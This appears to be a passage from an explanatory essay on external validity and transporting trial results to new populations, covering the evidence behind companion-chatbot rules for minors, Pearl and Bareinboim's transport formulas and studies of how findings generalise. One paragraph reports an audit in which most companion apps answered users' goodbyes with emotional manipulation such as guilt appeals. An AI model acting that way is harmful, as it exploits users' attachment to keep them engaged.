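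Williams acknowledges the method's limits. A map can help predict whether an effect will be larger, smaller or absent, but not its exact size. (Selection diagrams, a related but more formal method, mark suspected differences on a causal graph to show whether a calculation can correct for them.) Each change to a measure also makes the original trial less relevant. For example, teaching mothers-in-law is a sensible change, but the success in Tamil Nadu is not evidence that it works.

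### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Under California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, a company that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material away from them. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in Congress. As introduced, it would go much further, requiring companies to verify ages and barring minors from AI companions altogether. That same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, saying it might end up keeping minors off conversational AI entirely.

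A supporter of a ban might cite *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people, with a mean age of 39.9, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

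One could easily go on to argue that less use would be good for people, especially the young. The map below shows what a ban for under-18s would need.

| Step | Assumption | Does it hold for minors? | What the trial by Fang and colleagues adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies identify users under 18 | Age checks work and are hard to evade | Depends on the method of checking | Nothing |
| Minors stop using AI for companionship | They don't switch to general assistants or to apps that ignore the law | Doubtful | A general assistant, ChatGPT, can hold daily personal conversations |
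| They spend the time in a better way | They have friends, family or other support to turn to | True of some and not of others | Nothing |
| They become less lonely and less dependent | Companion use was making them so | Unsettled | An association among adults using ChatGPT |

Even for the last step, the trial is weaker evidence than its design suggests. Fang and colleagues randomised how people talked to the chatbot and what about, but people chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and likely to talk longer. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end and socialised slightly less, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

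The clearest result of the randomisation is that people with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those using text. A chatbot's design can therefore change how much people use it. This is an assumption behind California's break reminders, although nobody in the trial received a reminder. Among people who talked for equal lengths of time, both voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent than the text group. That comparison is less secure because the voice changed how long people talked, so people with equal times may differ between groups in other ways.

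The personal conversations were the part of the trial closest to companionship. For the same amount of use, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

Another gap is age, because the participants were all adults. Older participants tended to become slightly more dependent, but this trend comes from an exploratory analysis and doesn't justify concluding that 14-year-olds are safer than their parents. Adolescents may respond differently. Talking to a chatbot in the evening may leave both adults and teenagers with less time for friends, and teenagers may also lose practice in making them.

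Later studies fill some of the gaps. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games, and the researchers found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and at a follow-up four weeks later the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest harm, and it wasn't a study of children.

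By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. The larger problem is that people again chose how much to use the chatbot, so unhappiness may have led them to use it more.

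The case for protecting minors can also rest on rare, severe harms that these averages could miss. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, killed himself. A lawsuit doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, but a trial like that of Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out such a harm either. If it happened to one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would most likely contain no cases. Researchers also can't ethically assign children to a product they suspect is harmful. They could instead offer help with cutting down to a random selection of young people who already use companions, which would test the last two steps of the map directly.

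Some rules can also be justified in far fewer steps than a ban. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. These tactics increased engagement in a general-population sample. A legislature can forbid companies to use them on children without first showing that chatbots make children lonely, because the pressure is objectionable in itself and the company controls it. Rules against sexual content have a similar basis.

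The case for a ban depends on every step in the table. A ban could also take away something that a few minors rely on, because chatbots eased loneliness and may have helped prevent suicide in earlier studies cited by Fang and colleagues. Whether to pass a ban before anyone has established the steps depends on whether an unnecessary ban would be worse than a delay in passing a necessary one.

### The extrapolator's circle

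Filling in the third column of such a map raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To be sure that adolescents respond to chatbots as adults do, researchers would have to find out how adolescents respond, and then they would no longer need the adult trial. Khosrowi (2019) describes the general problem in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose that in the study *X* affects *Y* by changing *Z*. If investigators confirm that *X* changes *Z* in the target, and that *Z* changes *Y* there, they have already shown that *X* affects *Y* in the target without using the study's result.

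Steel replies that the investigator doesn't need to check the whole chain. Any early difference between the study and the target will show up further along, so it's enough to compare them at a later stage through which any effect must pass. His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould, which causes liver cancer much more readily in some animal species than in others because their bodies process it differently. To find out whether humans are vulnerable, researchers can look for a late sign that the process has occurred, such as damage to the DNA of liver cells, and rely on the animal experiments for the rest.

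Khosrowi doubts that this will help with most policies. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. A policymaker usually wants to predict the effect of something that nobody in the target has yet experienced, so there are no late stages to compare. Reiss adds that researchers often don't understand the mechanism well enough even in the study, and that Steel concedes how hard this is in the social sciences.

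The rules for minors involve both kinds of question. Many minors already use companion chatbots, so researchers can look for late signs of harm now, for instance whether heavy users see their friends less often than before they started. Predicting the effect of a ban is harder, because it depends on where young people would go instead. Khosrowi suggests that economists use more qualitative evidence for such predictions. Researchers could start by interviewing teenagers about what they would do without the app and by studying the experience of Character.AI's users, since the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

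Khosrowi also warns against the popular shortcut of measuring how the study and the target differ in features such as age or income and then adjusting the result. This corrects for a target that has more or fewer people of some kind, but not for a feature that has a different effect there. In Khosrowi's example, extra tutoring makes schooling more effective in one population, but in another, classmates look down on pupils who need it, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse. Adjusting for the amount of tutoring would then push the prediction in the wrong direction.

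The circle is a more serious obstacle to proving that a measure will work than to discovering that it won't. A planner in Bangladesh who asked a few families which member served the food would have learned very little about the size of any effect on children's nutrition, but the answer would have been enough to stop the programme from going ahead unchanged.

### Whether to start from the study at all

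Reiss would drop most of this discussion because, he argues, the idea of external validity encourages bad reasoning. It leads people to think they must first establish a claim in an experiment and then ask how far it extends. He would start with a hypothesis about the target setting and ask what evidence could establish it. For example, a legislator worried about teenagers would start with the hypothesis that a ban would make teenagers in the state safer, and would probably turn to school surveys, clinics and the teenagers themselves long before considering a trial of 40-year-olds using ChatGPT.

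This is sound advice about where to begin, and a mechanism map that starts from the measure already follows it. Reiss also argues that a study can be useful even if nobody claims that its conclusion holds in the target. For example, a regulator who learns that people talk longer to an engaging voice might examine the voices in children's apps without assuming that children react the same way.

But the concept is harder to avoid when somebody offers the adult trial as evidence that chatbots harm teenagers. The legislator then has to decide whether the result applies to teenagers, which is a question about external validity even if nobody uses the term. *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson, 2024) keeps the term and defines it through the mechanisms that produce effects in different settings, which is close to what Cartwright means by a causal role. Starting from the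 target still requires such judgments, because a law also has to work for next year's teenagers and chatbots.

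## Calculating the effect in a different population

A regulator weighing the warning against its cost needs to know how large the warning's effect would be in the target population. A mechanism map doesn't show the size of the effect, but the regulator can sometimes calculate it from the trial's results and a description of that population.

Take a second invented trial of the warning, smaller than the first and with different results. It has 1,000 adult users, 800 of them novices and 200 experienced, and half of each group sees the warning. The error rate is the percentage of users who pass on at least one wrong figure in a month. Among novices, the warning lowers the error rate from 30% to 20%, a change of −10 points. Among experienced users it raises the rate from 8% to 10%, a change of +2. The effect across the whole trial is

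0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (+2) = −8 + 0.4 = −7.6 points.

Only 30% of the adults whom the regulator's rule would cover are novices. If both groups react as they did in the trial, the effect on those adults is

0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × (+2) = −3 + 1.4 = −1.6 points.

The warning still helps on average, but only about a fifth as much. To calculate this, the regulator needs the effect in each group as well as the overall result, and researchers often don't publish the group effects. Muller (2014), in *Randomised trials for policy*, cites the economist Charles Manski's complaint that reports of clinical trials include little about how the effect varied between patients, even though doctors know a great deal about their own patients.

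### The transport formula

The sum above is a simple case of a formula that the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have analysed in detail. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), they wanted to state the assumptions under which a result carries over, whereas most earlier writers on external validity listed threats to it. They suspect that researchers prefer to cite threats because it makes them look cautious, while stating assumptions invites criticism.

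In their notation, P stands for probabilities in the study population and P* for probabilities in the target. The outcome is y, z is the group a person belongs to, and do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as in a trial, instead of letting people choose it. The derivation takes three steps:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x))

= Σ P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

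The first line divides the target into groups and adds them up, which is always valid. The second uses the fact that the treatment can't change which group a person is in, since a warning doesn't give a novice years of practice. The third replaces the target's unknown results within each group with the trial's results. Subtracting the total without the warning from the total with it gives the rule used above: the effect in the target is the sum of each group's effect in the trial times that group's share of the target.

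Demographers have made this kind of adjustment for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim contributed a method for deciding when the third step is justified. They start with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. They then add a square with an arrow pointing to each variable that may arise differently in the two populations, and call the result a selection diagram.

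In the warning example, arrows run from the warning and from experience to errors. One square points to experience, because something about the target's workplaces gives them fewer novices. No square points to errors, which assumes that a novice who sees the warning is as likely to make an error in the target as in the trial, and likewise for experienced users and for people without the warning. Whoever draws the diagram has to defend that assumption with knowledge of both places, and a mechanism map can help.

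The formula is valid if the measured features account for every difference between the populations that matters to the outcome. If the regulator knows a person's experience and whether they saw the warning, also knowing which population they belong to should not change the predicted chance of a mistake. The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target population also took part in the trial.

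Some differences between populations need no correction. Hospital staff may be keener than office workers to switch on an optional warning, but this doesn't affect the calculation, because the trial assigned the warning at random and the rule would show it to everyone. Pearl and Bareinboim also call their conditions a worst case, because the conditions allow any variable to alter the effect of any other. If bad lighting adds 5 points to the hospital's error rate with or without the warning, the warning's effect stays the same, but researchers need to know that lighting works this way before they can skip the correction.

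### Why the causal story matters

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the method by applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York City. In the simplest version, New Yorkers are older and the effect depends on age. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the formula above is correct, with age as the group.

Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Skills don't affect the treatment or the outcome, but they are correlated with age, and New Yorkers have different skills from Angelenos. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment, and adjusting for language skills would introduce an error. If the skills differ because New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result may be wrong. The data on skills could look identical in both situations,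 so the researchers can't use a statistical test on them to determine which formula to use.

The office warning could easily have this problem. A company may not know how experienced its users are and may use the age of their accounts instead. Suppose every novice in the trial had a new account and every experienced user had an old one. A second company then switches all its staff from a rival's assistant, so every account is new, but 70% of the staff have years of practice. Adjusting for account age would predict an effect of −10 points, but the actual effect would be −1.6.

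Pearl and Bareinboim's third version concerns something that the treatment changes, such as a biological marker that a drug lowers to prevent a disease. For the warning, the equivalent is whether users check a figure against its source. Suppose, with new numbers, that 60% of warned users and 20% of unwarned users check, and that the error rate is 5% for people who check and 15% for those who don't. The overall error rate is then 9% with the warning (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15) and 13% without it, so the effect is −4 points. In a busier workplace, the warning raises the share who check only from 20% to 30%. The error rate there is 12% with the warning and 13% without it, so the effect is −1 point.

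Somebody who treated "checks figures" as a group like "novice" would get an effect of zero, because among people who check the warning makes no difference, and among people who don't check it makes none either. The correct formula weights the trial's results by how many people in the target check when they see the warning, and separately by how many check when they don't:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)

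The regulator can observe those shares only if some people in the target population have already seen a similar warning, and only if those people would not have checked unusually often without it. The formula also fails if an unmeasured trait, such as conscientiousness, makes people both more likely to check and less likely to make mistakes.

### When no formula exists

For some diagrams, no formula gives the right answer. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) describes the simplest case, in which something unmeasured influences both who takes the treatment and the outcome, and the populations also differ in a way that directly affects the outcome. For instance, careful staff may be more likely to switch on an optional warning and less likely to make mistakes, while a hospital's software also affects mistakes in some unknown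 way. The trial was run with different software, and the hospital's own records compare careful people with careless ones, so neither shows the warning's effect at that hospital.

To prove that the effect can't be calculated, Bareinboim and Pearl construct two imaginary worlds that fit the diagram and produce the same data. In both, the trial has the same results and everyone in the target population currently has the outcome. But if everyone in that population had to take the treatment, all of them would still have the outcome in one world and only half would in the other. A bigger trial wouldn't help, because it would also produce the same data in both worlds.

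Bareinboim and Pearl also provide an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and returns a correct formula whenever one exists. If it returns no formula, the researcher needs another assumption or different data, such as a small trial in the target population.

Several studies together may provide what no single study can. For example, one trial might show how novices react and another how minors do. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, contrasts this with the usual practice of taking a weighted average of many studies, which he describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He would take from each study only the part that also holds in the target population. However, the algorithm assumes that the diagram is correct, and in practice people may disagree about where the squares belong.

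### People and tasks the trial left out

A trial can leave out tasks as well as people. *From More to Better*, a 2026 paper by Chou, Schultzberg and other researchers at technology companies and universities, gives the example of a two-week experiment on a coding agent. The experiment covers routine debugging, but after the release users start asking the agent to migrate software from one system to another. The company can adjust for debugging being more or less common than in the experiment, but it can't work out the effect on migrations from debugging data, however much it has.

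Suppose now that a quarter of all the people covered by the regulator's rule are minors. The trial had none, but a school survey shows that 20% of them currently pass on a wrong figure in a month. The adults, who make up the other three-quarters, contribute 0.75 × (−1.6) = −1.2 points. If m is the unknown effect on minors, the overall effect is

−1.2 + 0.25 × m.

At best the warning prevents every mistake by minors, so their error rate falls from 20% to 0 and m is −20. At worst every minor makes a mistake, so the rate rises to 100% and m is +80. The overall effect therefore lies between −1.2 − 5 = −6.2 and −1.2 + 20 = +18.8 points. This range requires no assumption about how minors react, but it's so wide that the regulator can't tell from it whether the warning does any good.

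The regulator could also assume that the effect on minors lies between the effects on the two adult groups, −10 and +2. The overall effect is then between −1.2 − 2.5 = −3.7 and −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7. This shrinks the range from 25 points to 3 and leaves only values at which the warning helps.

| What the regulator knows or assumes about minors | Effect on minors | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their current error rate | −100 to +100 | −26.2 to +23.8 |
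| Their current error rate is 20% | −20 to +80 | −6.2 to +18.8 |
| In addition, the warning doesn't raise their error rate | −20 to 0 | −6.2 to −1.2 |
| Their current error rate is 20%, and the effect lies between those on novices and experienced adults | −10 to +2 | −3.7 to −0.7 |
| They react like the average adult in the target | −1.6 | −1.6 |

The school survey alone halves the range, without any experiment on minors. The assumption that the warning can't make minors worse is hard to defend, because the warning made experienced adults worse. The assumption in the fourth row is more plausible, though minors could fall outside the adult range if, for example, they treat figures without a warning as guaranteed to be right.

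The regulator can conclude that the warning helps overall without the fourth row. Setting −1.2 + 0.25 × m to zero gives m = +4.8, so the warning reduces errors overall as long as it raises the minors' error rate by less than 4.8 points. That claim is easier to defend than an exact estimate for minors, and easier to check in a small trial.

According to Muller, Manski wants researchers to report ranges like these more often instead of single figures, but in many cases only strong assumptions make the range narrow enough to be useful. The table at least shows which conclusions depend on which assumption. Reporting only −1.6 for the whole population would hide the assumption that minors react like adults.

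Researchers can also respond to missing overlap by estimating the effect only for a population that the data do cover. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for a related problem within a single study, where some kinds of people always or never receive the treatment. The regulator could likewise report −1.6 for adults and give no figure for minors.

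*Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) offers a compromise that also works for applying a trial's result to a new population. The method relaxes the requirement that the reweighted sample match the target population on every feature, while trying to preserve the original question. The estimate still answers that question if the features that change the effect match, but otherwise it may answer a slightly different one. Either approach is reasonable if the researchers state which population the estimate describes.

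### Weighting, modelling, or both

The regulator can do the sum by hand when there are two groups. But real trials record age, job, language, experience and much else, and the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of participants. Statisticians then choose among three methods.

The first is to weight the participants so that the trial's sample resembles the target. In the example, each novice counts as 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 of a person and each experienced user as 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 people, so the 800 novices count as 300 and the 200 experienced users as 700. When there are many features, researchers estimate how likely each kind of person was to be in the trial, and give more weight to the kinds that were less likely. If these estimates are wrong, the weights will be too.

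Outcome modelling predicts what would happen in the target population without adjusting the sample. The researchers fit one model to participants who saw the warning and another to those who didn't. They then use both models to predict each target user's chance of a mistake with and without the warning, and average the differences. This works if the models accurately describe how the outcome depends on the features. The models will also produce figures for people unlike anyone in the trial. For example, a straight line fitted to users aged 20 to 60 gives a prediction for a 14-year-old, but the output doesn't show that this prediction is a guess.

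Doubly robust estimation combines weighting and outcome modelling. It starts with the outcome model's prediction for the target and corrects it using the model's errors in the weighted trial data. Suppose an analyst fits a model in which the warning has the same effect on everybody, −7.6 points. The real effect was −10 for novices and +2 for experienced users, so the model's errors (real minus predicted) are −2.4 and +9.6. Weighted by the target's shares, the correction is 0.3 × (−2.4) + 0.7 × 9.6 = +6.0, which gives the right answer, −7.6 + 6.0 = −1.6. If the outcome model had been right and the weights wrong, there would have been no systematic errors to correct, and the answer would again have been right. In a large enough sample, only one of the two models has to be correct, so this method is usually the best default. Weighting or outcome modelling alone can still be more precise in some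 cases, for example when the effect hardly varies and a few participants have enormous weights.

All three methods can give very uncertain results when a group is small, even if the trial was large enough to estimate its own average effect. In the invented trial, the average effect was −7.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12.6 to −2.6, so the warning clearly helped participants on average. For the target population, the estimated effect is −1.6, with an interval from about −7.4 to +4.2, because 70% of the estimate now depends on only 200 experienced users. With the same mix of participants, the trial would have needed about 13,000 people to show that an effect of −1.6 was probably not due to chance.

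Chance can also mislead researchers about which groups to use. Muller criticises the habit of dividing participants into subgroups after a trial has ended, often using data collected for some other purpose. If the effect is the same for everyone and a researcher compares 20 subgroups with the rest, about one will look different at the usual 5% level. Putting that subgroup into the transport formula adds error to the estimate by correcting for a difference that doesn't exist.

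An unmeasured effect modifier is a worse problem because none of the three methods can detect it. Suppose the effect of +2 on experienced users was an average of −2 for those with time to check and +6 for those in a hurry, with equal numbers of each in the trial. If 90% of the target's experienced users are in a hurry, the average effect on them is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 6 = +5.2. The effect on all adults in the target is then −3 + 0.7 × 5.2 = +0.64, so the warning slightly increases errors. All three methods would still give −1.6 if the trial didn't record who was in a hurry.

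### Carrying over only the direction

A regulator who only needs to know whether the warning reduces errors in the target population, not by how much, can rely on weaker assumptions.

Researchers can prepare for this by varying the trial. They might test the warning in several kinds of workplace, with different wordings, or with several measures of error, choosing versions so that the effect in the target should lie between the smallest and largest effects they find. If the warning reduces errors in every version, and the effect in the target does lie in that range, the warning also reduces errors in the target. The researchers don't have to know which features change the effect or how common those features are.

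Suppose the researchers test the warning in offices, schools, hospitals and call centres, and the p-values for a reduction in errors are 0.004, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.300. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the warning didn't help.) They can't claim a reduction in all four places, because that requires every p-value to be below 0.05. They can test a weaker claim by multiplying the smallest p-value by 4, the second smallest by 3 and the third by 2. The results are 0.016, 0.030 and 0.040, all below 0.05, so there is good evidence that the warning reduces errors in at least three of the four places.

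That's useful, but it doesn't guarantee the direction of the effect in a fifth place. If the warning increases errors in the fourth place, it could also increase them in the fifth. The invented trial has the same problem, because the warning helped novices and harmed experienced users. If we assume that the effect on minors falls between those two effects, the warning could either help or harm minors. The overall effect in the fourth row of the table must still be a reduction in errors, because minors make up only a quarter of the population.

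### How far the population would have to shift

A regulator who doesn't know the target population's exact make-up can calculate how much it would have to differ from the trial to change the conclusion. In the warning example, if p is the share of novices, the reduction in errors is 10p − 2(1 − p). This is zero when p is one-sixth, so the warning helps on average in any adult population with more than about 17% novices, provided both groups react as in the trial. The target's 30% is well above that. But if the regulator considers the warning worthwhile only if it reduces errors by at least 2 points, the share of novices must be at least a third, and the target's 30% is too low.

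*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) extends this idea to trials with many features. The method finds the mix of participants closest to the trial's own that overturns the result. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical populations and grows as they become easier to tell apart from a sample of their members. In the warning example, the nearest mix that cancels the benefit is 0.93 from the trial, and the target's adults are at 0.58. Spini suggests that researchers report the smallest distance that overturns a result next to the estimate and its standard error.

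Comparing the averages of two populations wouldn't be enough to show that a policy will have the same effect in both. Suppose a policy helps people on low incomes and harms people on high ones. Its overall effect could be very different in a target population with the same average income but more people at both extremes.

Spini applies the measure to a lottery that Oregon held in 2008 for the chance to enrol in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Winning reduced the probability of having to pay medical costs out of pocket by 5.8 percentage points. The smallest shift in population characteristics that would cancel this effect is 0.327. Spini then used census data to find people in each state who roughly met the lottery's eligibility rules, and compared their race, sex, age, education and urban or rural home with those of the participants. Twenty-four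 states differed from the participants by less than 0.327, including Texas at 0.184 and Florida at 0.227. California, at 0.360, was just above the threshold. The effect may well hold there too, because a large difference between populations doesn't always weaken an effect, but the measure can't guarantee it.

The guarantee is also weaker than the count of 24 suggests. The original researchers used smoking as a rough indicator of health, and it mattered more to this result than any other feature, but the census has no equivalent. If differences in health add as much distance as all the other features combined, only Oregon, Washington and Colorado remain. The figure of 0.327 is also an estimate, with a standard error of 0.102, and Spini advises paying attention to the lower end of its range. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 0.16, which leaves the same three states even if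 differences in health add no distance.

Other results from Oregon are more fragile. A shift of 0.054 could cancel the increase in prescriptions, and even the people in Oregon who would roughly have qualified are 0.127 away from the participants.

The measure accounts only for differences in the makeup of the populations. It assumes that a 55-year-old urban smoker, for example, would respond to insurance in the same way in Texas as in Oregon, even though the two states have different hospitals and different help for the uninsured. It also leaves out kinds of people who weren't in the study, so it can't show whether the result for the warning would still hold if minors were added.

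### Whether these assumptions are weaker than those of non-experimental studies

When people choose their own treatment, a researcher has to assume that the data include every feature that affects both the choice and the outcome. Many economists prefer randomised trials because they find that assumption hard to believe.

Muller argues that applying a trial's result to another population requires an assumption like the one needed to compare treated and untreated people in a non-experimental study. The researcher compares people in the trial with people in the target population, and must assume that the data include every feature that differs between the two groups and changes the effect. Both kinds of comparison also need overlap, which in a non-experimental study means that every kind of person must appear both with and without the treatment. Muller concludes that it makes little sense to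 demand strict proof of a trial's internal validity and then accept a rough impression that the target population is similar enough.

To calculate the effect, the researcher has to know in advance which features change it, measure all of them in both populations, and have enough participants of every kind to estimate the effect on each. The features must also mean the same thing in both places. Muller gives the example of racial categories, which differ between countries. The meaning of "experienced user" could vary too, if one company counts years and another counts hours. Muller considers knowing the features in advance among the hardest requirements, for much the same reason as Cartwright: people tend to randomise when they don't know all the relevant features.

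The comparison is largely right, but the trial still helps. A researcher who applies a non-experimental result to another population needs both assumptions, one to believe the result and another to transfer it, while a trial result requires only the second. That second assumption can also be somewhat weaker than the first. A feature that raises the error rate by the same amount with and without the warning would bias a comparison between people who chose the warning and people who didn't, if it were more common in one group. It wouldn't bias the transported effect, because it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other.

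Researchers can also partly test the assumption before anybody in the target sees the warning. Muller describes a method by the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, who used the outcomes of untreated participants in one trial to predict those of untreated participants in another. In the warning trial, 30% of unwarned novices and 8% of unwarned experienced users made mistakes, so the target's adults should currently have an error rate of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6%. If the actual rate is 25%, the two populations differ in some way that the data on experience don't capture, and the regulator should identify the difference before relying on −1.6. A rate close to 14.6% would support the assumption but wouldn't prove that people in the target will react to the warning in the same way, because none of them has seen it yet.

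## How findings have fared in other places, at larger scale and later in time

Any formula for applying a result to a new population assumes that similar people react in similar ways in both places. Economists have checked how often this holds by using some results from repeatedly studied interventions to predict the others. The accuracy of these predictions gives a regulator a rough idea of how far to trust a result from elsewhere.

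### Other places

The largest collection of such results comes from development economics. In *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, Vivalt describes gathering data through AidGrade, a non-profit research organisation, on programmes such as cash transfers and deworming. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) found that effects varied a great deal between studies, partly in predictable ways. For example, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after allowing for study size.

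The forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* quotes Vivalt's estimate that after one study finds a significant positive effect, the next has about a 32% chance of finding one too, a 61% chance of finding no significant effect and a 7% chance of finding a significant negative effect.

A programme with exactly the same effect everywhere could produce a figure like the 61%. If each study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect, two-thirds of the follow-up studies would find nothing significant. The 7% is harder to explain by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a programme with no effect gives a significant negative result only 2.5% of the time, and a helpful programme does so even less often, so some of the reversals are probably real.

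Averaging many trials doesn't remove this variation. Suppose 20 companies test the office warning, and on average it prevents 3 faulty documents in every 100, with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from −4 to −2, which looks safe. But suppose the true effect also varies between companies, with a standard deviation of 2. The range for the next company is then

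−3 ± 1.96 × √(0.5² + 2²) = −3 ± 4.0,

or about −7 to +1. More trials would shrink the 0.5 but not the 2. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one company in fifteen would see more mistakes with the warning, however many trials had gone well elsewhere.

Vivalt's programmes differed in content as well as location, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation came from location. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, avoided this problem by using a natural experiment, in which chance, not a researcher, sorts people into groups. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, since many want at least one boy and one girl. Censuses record children's sexes in much the same way everywhere, so the researchers could repeat the comparison in 142 census samples from 61 countries, covering nearly 12 million women.

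On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about 4 percentage points. According to a summary from the IGC, an economic research centre, the effect ranged from slightly below zero to 15 points.

Dehejia and colleagues then used each census to predict the effect in the others. When two places were alike, the errors averaged about zero. When they differed by one standard deviation in mothers' education, national income or women's employment, the prediction was off by 7 or 8 points, more than the average effect.

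The differences that mattered most depended on the outcome. For third births, they were the mothers' ages and the country's fertility rate. The economists also predicted how having two children of the same sex affected whether mothers worked, and for that the share of women in work mattered far more than anything else. Physical distance hardly affected the predictions for births. A ten-year gap between two censuses went with an error of about 5 points, but almost all of that disappeared once the economists allowed for the other differences, so in this case the findings became dated mainly because conditions changed.

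Adjusting for national features also reduced the errors much more than adjusting for individual ones. Adjusting for each woman's age and schooling helped somewhat with births and not at all with work, while adjusting for features such as national income helped with both. This is a problem for the usual methods of reweighting a trial, which rely on individual features. A trial in a single country can't show how national features change an effect, because everyone in it shares them.

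Predictions improved as evidence accumulated. When the economists relied on the most similar earlier census, their errors ranged from −5 to +8 points at first, and from −3 to +2 points after 1985, by which time they had 54 samples. Averaging all available results gave less accurate predictions. A neighbouring country's result from about the same time also tended to be a better predictor than the target country's own earlier result, which was usually at least ten years old.

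Even under these unusually good conditions, with the same intervention, the same outcomes and enormous samples, the predictions took dozens of censuses to become reliable. A regulator with two or three trials of the warning can't expect to predict as well.

### Places that volunteer

Nobody chose the countries in the fertility study because of their results, but a trial can only run where someone agrees to host it. Campbell and Stanley worried about this with the school system that agreed after nine others had refused.

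Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) shows that results from the sites most willing to host a trial can be a misleading guide to effects elsewhere. The company Opower sent American households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and utilities tested the letters in 111 randomised trials. Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten trials to predict the savings in the next 101, and the predictions were much too high. Utilities in environmentally minded areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy.

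Ten successful randomised trials would persuade most regulators. Adjusting for the measured differences between households did not remove the bias, which Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, attributes to differences between sites that the data apparently didn't capture.

Ahlin also considers treatments that could do harm and that managers agree to test only if they expect a benefit. Suppose the warning would cut errors from 13 to 8 per 100 documents in half of all companies and raise them from 10 to 13 in the other half. The average effect is −1 error per 100 documents. If managers can tell which half their company is in, only the first half volunteers, and every trial shows an effect of −5. A hundred more trials at willing companies would make the −5 estimate more precise but no closer to −1.

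A simple comparison without randomisation does better in this example. Companies that adopt the warning have 8 errors per 100 and companies that don't have 10, a difference of −2. This is partly luck, because two biases nearly cancel. Adopters benefit more from the warning, but they also had more errors to begin with. Ahlin proves that this can happen but doesn't show that it's common. It is safer to describe a randomised trial at willing sites as evidence about those sites only.

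Volunteering doesn't always distort results. Ahlin cites a study of a school nutrition programme in which few schools took part but the researchers found little evidence of bias. The problem is also smaller when the treatment is almost certainly harmless, because managers then have less reason to refuse.

Ahlin also describes work by the economists Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur, who showed that a flawed non-experimental estimate from the target setting can have a smaller typical error than estimates from several sound experiments elsewhere. A regulator with good records of errors in hospitals shouldn't ignore them just because the office trial was randomised.

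### Larger scale

When a programme expands, a different organisation often runs it. In Kenya, trials run by charities had found that contract teachers, who work on short fixed-term contracts, raised pupils' test scores. The government then planned to hire them nationally. In *Scaling Up What Works* (2013), Tessa Bold and colleagues randomly assigned schools across the country to receive a contract teacher through an international charity, one through the government, or none. Test scores rose where the charity provided the teacher but not where the government did.

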